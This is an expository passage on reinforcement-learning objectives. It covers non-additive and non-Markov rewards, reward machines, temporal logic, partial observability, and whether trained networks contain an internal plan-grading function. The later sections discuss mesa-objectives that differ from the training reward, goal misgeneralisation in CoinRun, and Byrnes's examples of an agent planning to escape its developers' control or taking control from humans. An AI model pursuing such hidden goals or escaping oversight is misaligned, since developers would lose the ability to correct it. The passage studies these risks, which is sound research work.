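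Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks, which they call modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses the task, for example by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But the designer has to know which states those are, and the same reward generally fails in another environment. Modal tasks show a limit on what a reward can refer to, but they are little evidence against additivity, because Skalse and Abate still add up the modal rewards over time.

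### Parties with different discount rates

A weighted sum also runs into trouble when the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted values gives:

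| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this isn't a quirk of the example. Suppose that each party's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the group is indifferent whenever every party is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the group's value must then be a weighted sum of the parties' values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If the group's preferences are also dynamically consistent with a discount factor γ, the parts that concern the future must satisfy

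w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′ = γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′)

where V₁′ and V₂′ are the values from the next step onward. These can vary separately from plan to plan, so the equation holds in general only if γ₁ and γ₂ both equal γ.

The agent can keep to its plan the same way a hyperbolic agent can, by multiplying each party's weight by that party's discount factor at every step. This adds one number per party to the state, the party's current weight. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

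To stay consistent, an agent must keep acting on its first-day preferences even if its preferences later change. Pitis proposes a compromise that gradually replaces the old weights with new ones. In a test case, the agent's preference shifts over ten steps from constant play to occasional play, and each plan is valued by the original preferences. If the agent ignores its old weights, it plays for five steps and then once every ten, for a value of 2.635. If it keeps 90 per cent of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten, for 3.105. If it keeps them entirely, the value rises to 3.2, but the agent works forever, whatever it later prefers.

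### Algorithms that don't add up rewards

Some algorithms pursue a non-additive goal directly. For the maximum reward, Gottipati and colleagues replace the sum in the Q-learning target with a maximum:

y = max( r, γ max Q(s′, a′) )

Repeating this update converges, but it gives wrong answers when chance is involved. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows this with an example in which γ = 1 and the first reward is 6. The agent then chooses between a riskier option, which gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, and a safer one, which gives 9 or 7 with equal probability. The largest reward along the way averages (12 + 6)/2 = 9 for the riskier option and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 for the safer one. But the recursion averages the second reward before comparing it with 6, which gives max(6, 6) = 6 for the riskier option and max(6, 8) = 8 for the safer one, so the agent wrongly chooses the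 safer option.

Their remedy is to add the best reward so far, y, to the state. The recursion becomes

v(s, y) = γ E( max( y′, v(s′, y′) ) | s ), with y′ = max(r, y)/γ

Dividing by γ at each step offsets the discount on later rewards, so the method still compares old and later rewards correctly. Each update shrinks errors by a factor of γ, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. At γ = 1, v(s, y) is y plus the expected improvement on y, so the method learns the same thing as an ordinary algorithm with rewards for improvement.

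Veviurko and colleagues tested maximum-reward versions of PPO and TD3 in mazes with intermediate rewards on the way to the goal. The maximum-reward versions worked whether there was a reward in every cell along the way or only in every second, third or fourth. The standard versions tended to learn worse policies when the rewards were further apart. A standard agent gives up reward when it leaves a rewarding cell, whereas a maximum-reward agent has already secured that reward and loses nothing by exploring. In two tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck, maximum-reward TD3 learned to reach the target and standard TD3 failed completely.

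These results show that agents can learn more easily from the maximum reward than from the sum of rewards. But a sum can still express these tasks, with a single reward for reaching the goal. A different choice of intermediate rewards would also have reduced how much the standard agents lost by leaving a rewarding cell.

Convex reinforcement learning scores a policy by a convex function of how often it takes each action in each state. Subramani and colleagues treat it as a special case of objectives that can be any function of these frequencies. Suppose an agent should divide its time evenly between two rooms. No fixed reward makes an even split better than every alternative, because staying in the room with the higher reward is always at least as good. An algorithm can instead recalculate the rewards as it learns, using the derivative of the objective. If the objective is to minimise x²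 + (1−x)², where x is the share of time in one room, the reward for each room is minus twice its current share. When the agent spends 70 per cent of its time in one room, that room's reward is −1.4 and the other's is −0.6, so the next small update shifts time towards the other room. The Bellman equation still applies within each update, but the rewards change between updates.

Skalse and Abate suggest a similar method for several objectives if the rule for combining them is smooth. At each policy gradient update, the derivative of the rule gives each objective a temporary weight. Their proof rules out a fixed weighted sum in these cases, but not weights that change during training.

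In submodular reinforcement learning, a new visit is worth less the more the agent has already covered. A drone that photographs a building gains little from a second picture of the same room. The designer could reward the drone for each new room, but the state would have to record which rooms it has photographed, and 30 rooms give more than a billion combinations. A policy gradient method can score whole flights instead, because it needs only a sample of the final score, not a value function computed recursively from state to state. But a single score per flight gives only a noisy estimate of how much each action contributed. The same problem arises when a language model gets one reward per answer.

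Risk-sensitive methods use different recursions for different attitudes to risk. For the exponential utility, with W(s) standing for the average of e^(−0.1G) from state s onward, the recursion multiplies where the Bellman equation adds:

W(s) = E( e^(−0.1r) W(s′) | s )

For other concave utilities, the agent can learn from a running total. A variance penalty takes an extra search. The variance is the smallest average of (G − m)² that any fixed number m can give, so for a penalty of c times the variance the algorithm can maximise the average of

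G − c(G − m)²

for one m after another and keep the best result. Each trial value of m gives an ordinary utility of the total, which a running total can handle. The search finds the best policy even though no single utility reproduces the whole ranking.

### Whether reward is enough in practice

David Silver and co-workers argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most of the behaviour found in natural and artificial intelligence. In 2022 Peter Vamplew and co-workers replied that developing and aligning artificial general intelligence requires several rewards rather than one. Subramani and colleagues cite the two papers as opposite positions, but the claims differ in scope. Silver's group's claim is about which abilities can arise from maximising some reward, so a goal that no reward can express doesn't refute it. Vamplew's group is also concerned with whether designers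 can get the behaviour they want.

Two results favour the defence. Skalse and Abate note that some reward makes any given policy optimal, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. In the 2019 framework, Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, then for any constant γ below 1 there is a reward under which that policy stays optimal and its value equals its true utility. With U* for the utility of acting optimally, the reward is

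R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E( U*(s′) )

An agent that maximises this reward perfectly behaves as the designer wants, even on the cliff.

Both results are less useful for training than they sound. The designer must already know the value of the best behaviour from every state to write down Pitis's reward. That reward is also not guaranteed to rank suboptimal policies correctly. On the cliff, an agent that never learns to jump down would learn to prefer the middle path, worth 0, to the high path, worth 50. This supports Vamplew and co-workers for agents that fall short of the optimum, particularly where the designer cares about minimum levels of safety. Skalse and Abate leave open whether anyone can bound the worst-case loss from using a single reward anyway.

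## Rewards and values that depend only on the current state

Most methods for handling non-additive goals add a record of the past to the state, such as a chemist's best score so far. Whether a goal needs such a record depends on what the state already contains. The Markov property covers two claims here, and either can fail without the other. The first is that the reward depends only on the current state and action, which is false if a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office but the state records only the robot's location. The second is that the agent can predict value from what it observes. This can fail when two corridors look the same to the robot's camera, even if the reward depends only on the robot's actual location.

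### Tasks that no reward on the state can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, took an environment with a fixed, finite set of states and asked which tasks a designer could express with a Markov reward. They considered three ways of stating a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all score higher than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
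- a ranking of courses of events of a fixed length, for example to prefer reaching a goal within thirty steps

For each of the three, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. A single exclusive-or example is enough for all of them.

Suppose a cook serves two courses, each either fish or meat, and the designer wants one of each in either order. The states are "first course" and "second course". Suppose some reward makes both orders optimal. A policy that is optimal from the start must choose an optimal action in every state it reaches, because otherwise a better action there would raise its return. So fish and meat are both optimal for each course. Any combination of optimal actions is optimal, so "fish, fish" and "meat, meat" are optimal too.

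Arithmetic gives the same answer. Write f₁ and m₁ for the rewards for fish and meat in the first course, and f₂ and m₂ for those in the second. Then

(f₁ + γm₂) + (m₁ + γf₂) = (f₁ + γf₂) + (m₁ + γm₂)

The two good dinners have the same total score as the two bad ones, so the good dinners can't both score higher than both bad ones, even if the two good dinners are allowed different scores. Abel and colleagues note that no choice of γ or transition probabilities changes this.

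They also give a less artificial example, in which a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state is the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

Human trainers may also give rewards that aren't Markov. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by James MacGlashan and co-workers that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not just its current state. A trainer might praise a dog for one step towards the door on the first day and expect more on the second.

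### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. For each policy, it computes how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of each of these frequencies times the corresponding unknown reward. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that there are none.

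Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare each one with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With four states and three actions, a policy has eight neighbours. Comparing neighbours is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can reach an optimal one through a series of single-state changes, none of which lowers its value. If every acceptable policy has a higher value than its unacceptable neighbours, such a series can never leave the acceptable set.

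The same reasoning explains the failures. The two good dinners differ in both courses, so changing one into the other a course at a time means passing through a bad dinner. The four policies for the robot on the grid likewise differ in every cell.

The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the task's description, but that description can be huge. With ten states and four actions in each, there are already about a million policies to rank. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. The designer has to know which environment the agent will act in, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

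Abel and colleagues tested how common the failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only needed higher value than the rest and could differ in value among themselves. Randomly chosen sets may not resemble the tasks designers care about, so these shares don't measure how often the problem arises in practice.

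They also tested a designed reward on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues point out that faster learning was to be expected, because the designed reward contained a lot of knowledge about the answer.

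### How much of this is a limit on reward?

Some of the inexpressible tasks concern states that the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot's policy keeps it in one room forever, but the designer also cares what it would do in a second room. No reward can distinguish two such policies that differ only in the second room, because their returns are the same. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so a designer who cares about what happens has no reason to prefer either. A designer might also care how the robot would behave in a fire, even if none occurs in training. If a fire is possible, it should have some probability in the environment, and a reward can then express the preference.

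The cook's task violates the axiom about time, because serving fish first reverses the ranking of the second courses. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and co-workers, in a later paper, fix such cases by constructing a larger state. For the cook, the state "second course" becomes "second course after fish" and "second course after meat", and the designer gives a reward of 1 for a second course that differs from the first. For the robot on the grid, the state must also record its first direction, which multiplies the number of states by up to five.

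The original two states were enough to predict what would happen next in the kitchen but couldn't describe what the designer wanted. The exclusive-or result therefore limits rewards only if the designer can't change the state. Abel and colleagues held the state fixed partly because, if the reward may depend on the whole history, the number of cases to learn about grows exponentially with the history's length, and an agent may never learn them. In practice, the designer needs a record of the history that is small enough to learn with and still captures the task.

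### A reward machine for delivering coffee

A reward machine is one such record. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of machine states, together with rules that move between them when the agent detects certain events. The machine's state determines which reward the agent gets for what it does next. In their example, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

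| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |

If anything else happens, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0.

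Suppose the coffee is four steps from the office, γ = 0.9, and the robot is on the path between them, one step from the office. If it has the coffee, the reward comes on the next step, so the value is 1. If it doesn't, it has to walk three steps to the coffee and four back to the office, so the value is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The reward for entering the office and the best direction to walk depend on both the robot's location and the machine state, so the usual algorithms work if they treat the pair as the state.

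However, the agent now has to learn about every combination of location and machine state. A building with 100 squares gives 200 combinations before the task ends. The number grows slowly if the task has a fixed order. Visiting ten places in order takes ten machine states, because the machine only has to record which place is next. If the robot can visit them in any order, the machine has to record which ones it has already visited, which takes 1,023 states, or 102,300 combinations with the locations.

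Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the experience an agent needs by giving it the machine's rules. The robot moves the same way whether or not it has coffee, so after one real step the program can work out what reward and next machine state would have followed from each machine state, and update the values for all of them. In their experiments on small grids and continuous control tasks, agents that used the machine's structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

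A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. It can record whether a robot has visited a room three times, or store a chemist's best score if scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, but it can't keep a running total of earnings that may grow forever. It also relies on detectors to identify events. If a detector wrongly registers that a robot has picked up coffee, the robot will predict a reward it won't receive.

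An agent can sometimes learn the machine, so the designer doesn't have to write it by hand. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) describes an agent that does this by running experiments on its environment, and resumes learning when the machine turns out to be incomplete. The method assumes that the agent can return to the starting state at any time. The paper also argues that tasks with history-dependent rewards are more the norm than the exception, because people often describe a task as a series of milestones.

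### Objectives in temporal logic

A designer can also state the task as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The coffee task becomes "eventually have coffee and after that eventually reach the office, and never step on a decoration before then". A program translates the formula into an automaton, which follows events as a reward machine does and checks whether the formula holds. The agent then learns on pairs of environment and automaton states.

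These formulas can also describe behaviour that never ends, such as "always eventually return to the charging station". The automaton accepts an endless run if certain transitions occur infinitely often. Kazemi and colleagues argue that discounting is poorly suited to such objectives, because the objectives concern the whole endless run, while a discounted return depends mostly on the beginning of the run.

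Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to a checkpoint forever and gets a reward of 1 for each visit. A dangerous route takes two steps and has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the robot on each trip, before it arrives. A safe route takes ten steps. Repeatedly taking the dangerous route will eventually destroy the robot, so that route satisfies the requirement with probability 0, while the safe route satisfies it with probability 1. But at γ = 0.9, the dangerous route has a value of about 3.7 and the safe route about 0.6. At γ = 0.99, the dangerous route still has the higher value, at about 13.6 compared with 9.6. At γ = 0.999, the safe route has the higher value.

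Kazemi and colleagues instead translate formulas into average-reward tasks. Their method handles only objectives that no finite beginning of a run can violate, such as visiting a checkpoint infinitely often. "Never step on a decoration" doesn't qualify, since one step can violate it permanently. The method can also maximise a second reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. On their benchmarks, it reliably found optimal policies from one continuous run of experience, including on tasks where earlier methods failed. Like most guarantees for average reward, theirs don't cover mistakes that can't be undone, such as destroying the patrol robot.

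### No formalism covers everything

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including discounted Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines are at least as expressive as Markov rewards, since a machine with one state gives an ordinary Markov reward. But in many pairs, each can express something that the other can't.

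| Objective | Score of a policy | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted return | A tiny change in the policy can't cause a jump in the score |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with rewards from the machine | The same |
| Average reward | Long-run reward per step | Differences that last only a finite time don't count |
| Temporal logic | Probability that the formula holds | If neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, there are only two possible scores |

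Under the formula "the machine is never destroyed", a workshop owner who always repairs a worn machine scores 1, while one who runs it one time in a million scores 0, although their discounted returns are almost equal. A designer who insists on certainty needs this jump in score, but it makes training harder, as it does with average reward.

The objectives at the top of the ranking are abstract and can express nearly anything. One example is an arbitrary function from policies to numbers. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise these objectives in general. Some of the equivalences they prove also have little practical use, such as the result that applying an arbitrary function to the discounted return can reproduce any utility over histories. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and γ = 0.1. A return of 1.011 then means that the agent took the first action,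 then the second, then the first twice more. The function can recover the whole history from the digits, but no ordinary network could learn from such a score.

The comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the environment's state alone, but an agent with a reward machine normally sees the machine's state too. It also keeps the discount factor constant. Within those limits, it gives designers a reason to choose a formalism for each task instead of looking for one that suits every task.

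### Two states that look the same

Even with a suitable reward, the agent may not be able to predict value from what it sees. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left into a corridor that ends in a reward of 10, or right into an identical-looking corridor that ends in no reward. Without discounting, the left corridor is worth 10 and the right one 0, but the value of the observation "corridor" depends on how often the robot is in each. The average is 9 if the robot turns left 90 per cent of the time, and 5 if it turns left half the time.

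Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, define the value of an observation X as this average:

V(X) = Σ P(s | X) V(s)

where P(s | X) is the share of the policy's visits to X in which the true state is s. The value of a true state also depends on the policy, but only on what the policy does from that state onward. The value of an observation depends on how the agent got there as well. In the example, changing the choice at the junction changes the value of "corridor", although nothing in either corridor has changed. The observation therefore has no fixed value that the agent could learn once and keep.

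One-step bootstrapping makes this worse. Both turns give a reward of 0 and lead to the observation "corridor", so they have the same target, V(corridor), and the robot never learns to prefer turning left. Singh and colleagues give a similar example and prove which values the one-step method converges to. They also prove that Q-learning's final values depend on how the agent explored. When the agent sees the true state, its exploration doesn't affect the final values, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

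Targets that include several real rewards help. With the parameter λ from generalised advantage estimation, the targets for left and right differ by 10λ, which is 9.5 at λ = 0.95. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that when agents can't see the full state, Q-learning often performs poorly, while Sarsa(λ), a related method that uses longer targets, often performs very well.

Longer targets can't help when look-alike states call for different actions. Singh and colleagues describe two such states. In each, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that is right in one state is wrong in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

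| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Choose the right action, seeing the true state | 10 |
| Alternate between the actions | 8 or 10, depending on the start |
| Choose at random | 0 |
| Always choose the same action | −8 or −10, depending on the start |

Choosing at random beats any fixed choice, whereas an agent that sees the true state never needs to randomise. The losses grow in proportion to R, so confusing just two states can lose the agent any amount of reward. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

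### What memory repairs

In both examples, the agent needs to remember only its last action. Deep networks get memory in three main ways.

Frame stacking gives the network the last few observations as a single input. One frame from a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, while two frames show both. Agents for Atari games commonly receive four frames. Frame stacking works when the missing information is recent, but it doesn't help a robot that needs a door code it saw a thousand steps ago.

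A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation, so in principle it can keep the door code for any length of time. But it has to learn which information to store before the relevance of that information is clear, and the training signal has to reach back across the whole delay. The list also has a fixed size, so new information can displace old information.

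Attention, the mechanism used in most language models, gives the network direct access to every earlier observation in its input, so the network does not have to copy the door code forward at each step. However, the amount of computation grows with the length of the input, and the agent loses anything that no longer fits.

Memory cannot reveal information that the agent never received, such as another player's cards in poker. The agent can at best estimate how likely each hidden state is, given everything it has seen. These probabilities, called a belief state, satisfy the Markov property. Singh and colleagues objected that estimating them takes a lot of data and computation, usually requires assumptions such as knowing the number of hidden states, and turns a finite set of states into a continuous range of beliefs. Seeing only part of the state can also change how far ahead the agent should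 plan, as Lefebvre and Durand found when they merged states into fewer observations.

### The text so far as a state

If a language model's state is all the text so far, its task is Markov by definition. This also removes the exclusive-or problem for finished answers, because "fish, meat" and "meat, meat" are different states, so a reward at the end can rank complete answers in any order.

A state never recurs within an answer, because every token makes the text longer. Different answers to the same question share only their opening words. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible texts of ten tokens. The guarantees for Q-learning and for tabular policies assume that the agent keeps returning to every state, which can't happen here. A critic has to estimate the value of a new text from the other texts it was trained on, so its accuracy depends on how well it generalises.

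Different states can then look alike in the critic's internal representation. Suppose a model sometimes makes a sign error early in a long calculation, and its chance of a correct answer is 0.9 without the error and 0.1 with it. If the critic's representation doesn't distinguish the two cases, the critic learns their average value. That average is 0.74 when 20 per cent of the calculations contain the error. If training reduces the share to 5 per cent, the average rises to 0.86, although the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed in either case. The critic's representation isn't Markov, even though the full text is still a Markov state because it contains the error.

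Long tasks can also make the state incomplete. Once the text exceeds the model's input limit, a program may delete the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Two histories that differ only in the deleted part then become the same state, and their shared value again depends on how often the policy produces each one.

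## Whether trained networks grade plans with one internal function

The remaining assumption is that the trained agent contains a single function that scores plans before the agent carries them out, and that the agent acts on the plan with the best score. This function would be separate from the reward function and the critic, which usually aren't used after training, and an agent can have a policy without having such a function. A deep Q-learning agent is an intermediate case, because it scores single actions but doesn't form plans.

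### A planner with a built-in grader

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games, grades plans because its designers wrote the formula. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain, it has three learned parts. One turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The last takes a hidden state and predicts its value and how likely each action is to be chosen. MuZero uses these parts to imagine a sequence of n actions and scores it as

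G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv(sₙ)

where the rewards are predictions and v(sₙ) is the predicted value of the last imagined state. This has the same form as the n-step target used in training, but MuZero also computes it while choosing a move.

Suppose MuZero ran the workshop at γ = 0.8 and the machine was worn. Running it scores 6, because no further reward follows. Repairing it and then running it scores −1 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.64 × 17.5 = 15, where 17.5 is the average value of a machine equally likely to be good or worn.

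Before each move, MuZero runs 800 such simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. An action's score is the average of G over the simulations that tried it. The search tries an action more often if it scores well or if the policy part gives it a high probability, and MuZero chooses its move based on these counts. The grade therefore affects the move indirectly, together with the policy.

The formula is additive and has a constant discount factor, γ, which is 0.997 in Atari games. That gives an effective horizon of about 333 decisions, or 22 seconds of play, since each decision lasts four frames. In Go, chess and shogi, γ is 1 and there are no rewards before the end of the game, so a plan's score is just the predicted result.

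The grading is also Markov by construction, because each prediction depends only on the previous hidden state and the chosen action. To make this workable, MuZero encodes recent history in the first hidden state. It uses the last 32 frames and actions in Atari games, and the last 100 positions in chess so that it can predict draws correctly.

A built-in formula can still grade plans badly, because v comes from a trained network. If that network wrongly gave the repaired machine's future a value of 0, the repair plan would score 3.8 and the agent would run the worn machine until it was destroyed. The network might also compute v by combining many separate rules of thumb, and the formula wouldn't show this.

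MuZero still played Atari games well when it was limited to one simulation and so chose moves from its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. An agent that grades plans can therefore play much like one that doesn't.

Most simulated robots and language models have no such formula. PPO needs its critic only for training, but the critic often shares layers with the actor, so some of what the critic learned may remain in the finished network. GRPO has no critic. If a network trained with either method grades plans internally, training must have produced the grader without anyone designing it.

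### Three accounts of what training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) centres on the idea that training might produce a network that grades plans with one internal function. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. A neural network that searches in this way is a mesa-optimiser, and the function it uses to score the options is its mesa-objective.

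The mesa-objective, the function a trained network uses internally to grade plans, may differ from the reward. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn full reward in training. The difference would appear only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

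Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that all trained networks are mesa-optimisers, and they describe the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. The main objection is that a network can do well with a large collection of learned shortcuts and no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Their definition allows any form of objective, so it would include both a network that scored each plan by its best moment and one that added up discounted rewards.

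In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes argues that an agent with an actor, a critic and a model of the world, a design he also attributes to the human brain, judges plans with its learned value function. The reward function can't judge them because it responds only to what actually happens. Training makes the value function approximate future reward, but its estimates can differ from the actual reward when the agent thinks of a plan unlike anything it has tried.

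Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but the person's learned values weigh against taking it, so the person never takes it and the reward never corrects those values. Some people go further and change what they will find rewarding, as when an alcoholic takes a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. If an agent is considering a plan to escape its developers' control, correcting its values after the plan has succeeded would be too late.

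The test of a value function is whether its values satisfy the Bellman equation for the agent's rewards, not whether they equal those rewards. Experience corrects violations of the equation only in the kinds of situation that the agent has met.

Byrnes also describes an agent that grades plans on more than their outcomes. It scores each plan by how well the plan fits two ideas, that there will eventually be many paperclips and that humans will remain in control, then combines the scores. A plan that takes control from humans and later returns it may end in the same state as a plan that never takes it, but it fits the idea of humans remaining in control much less well. A designer could imitate this with an additive penalty for every step without human control, but a brief loss of control would then lower the score only slightly. If the agent instead compares a whole plan with an idea, the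 plan's score need not be a sum of scores for individual steps.

This account is a limited guide to present networks because it concerns a kind of agent that Byrnes says nobody has invented yet, and whose programmers would build in the value function. Even in that design, the value function might learn to approve any plan that the world model predicts will serve the agent's goals. Those goals would then be in the world model, and a researcher who examined only the value function would miss them.

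Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not pursue reward. His argument concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no existing motive to press it. On this view, a trained policy may be a set of tendencies that different situations activate, without a single internal function that grades plans.

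Critics reply that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Suppose the trainer wrongly withholds reward for properly binned rubbish in 5 tasks out of 100, and the robot could have earned it by doing something else. A robot that simply tidies earns reward in 95 tasks, while one that correctly predicts what the trainer will reward earns it in all 100, so training should gradually favour prediction. Turner answers that an update can strengthen only what the agent does, so an agent that never tries the alternative is not trained towards it. If tidying and reward always coincide in training, reward favours both motives equally. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often tidying and reward diverge in training, and on whether the agent tries the alternative when they do.

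Another criticism is that Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished the training objective from whatever the network learns to pursue. The two accounts agree on that point but differ in emphasis. Hubinger and colleagues mainly analyse networks that search using an internal objective, while Turner doubts that training usually produces one clear objective.

### Many functions fit the same behaviour

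Watching an agent can't settle this disagreement. In *What is your discount factor?*, Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi study an unusually favourable case, in which the observer knows the rewards, the transition probabilities, the agent's action in every state, and that the agent maximises discounted return. Even with γ as the sole unknown, the observer can usually narrow it only to a range of values.

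In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 on every later step. Waiting is worth γ/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/2, so an agent that waits could have a γ of 0.6 or 0.999.

Kalat and colleagues use a result by Richard Smallwood to find the range in larger tasks. As γ rises from 0 towards 1, the best policy changes at a finite number of points, and each change affects the action in only one state. The observer therefore compares the agent's policy with every policy that differs from it in one state, and solves for the γ at which the two policies are equally good. In a task with four states and two actions, this takes four comparisons. The answer can be several separate ranges, because the best policy can switch back and forth as γ rises.

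Their four-state example has one best policy for γ below about 0.38, another for γ between 0.38 and 0.91, and a third for γ above 0.91. These ranges widen if the observer allows for an agent that is only nearly optimal. With a tolerance of 0.1 on their measure, the third policy fits every γ from 0.09 upwards. Trained networks are rarely exactly optimal, so the wider range is more realistic.

If the rewards are unknown too, any policy can be made optimal at every γ by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to anything else. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar function to show that even a bottle cap appears to maximise something. They use the term "behavioural objective" for the function that behaviour appears to maximise, to distinguish it from the "mesa-objective" that a network actually uses.

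Inconsistent behaviour is also hard to interpret. *Reward Function Design* discusses a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap it back. This wastes money if the customer cares which pizza arrives, but it makes sense if the customer enjoys sending the waiter back and forth. Byrnes credits Rohin Shah with the point that preferences over whole histories can fit any behaviour.

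An observer can narrow the range of γ further by changing the environment so that the agent faces choices with different thresholds. This assumes the agent has the same γ in every task, which is part of what the observer wants to find out.

Changing the environment can also show that an agent has learned something other than the intended goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-workers trained agents on the platform game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, much as in the red doors example.

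The CoinRun result shows that high reward in training doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the agent had a plan-grading function. An agent that scored plans by how close they came to the right-hand wall would run past the coin, and so would one that had learned to run right and jump over obstacles without scoring plans. The experiment therefore can't show whether a grader is single, additive or Markov.

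### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence for learned planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks use a design called DRC, which updates its memory three times before each move. They have no built-in model of the game and no search procedure, but they solve more levels when given extra time to compute before moving.

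Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. The probes used the activity at a single square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

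To test whether the plans mattered, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route and edited the network's activity to represent the long one. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. Each figure averages five probes, on 200 levels of each type:

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route, trained probes | Agent takes long route, random probes | Box takes long route, trained probes | Box takes long route, random probes |
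|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
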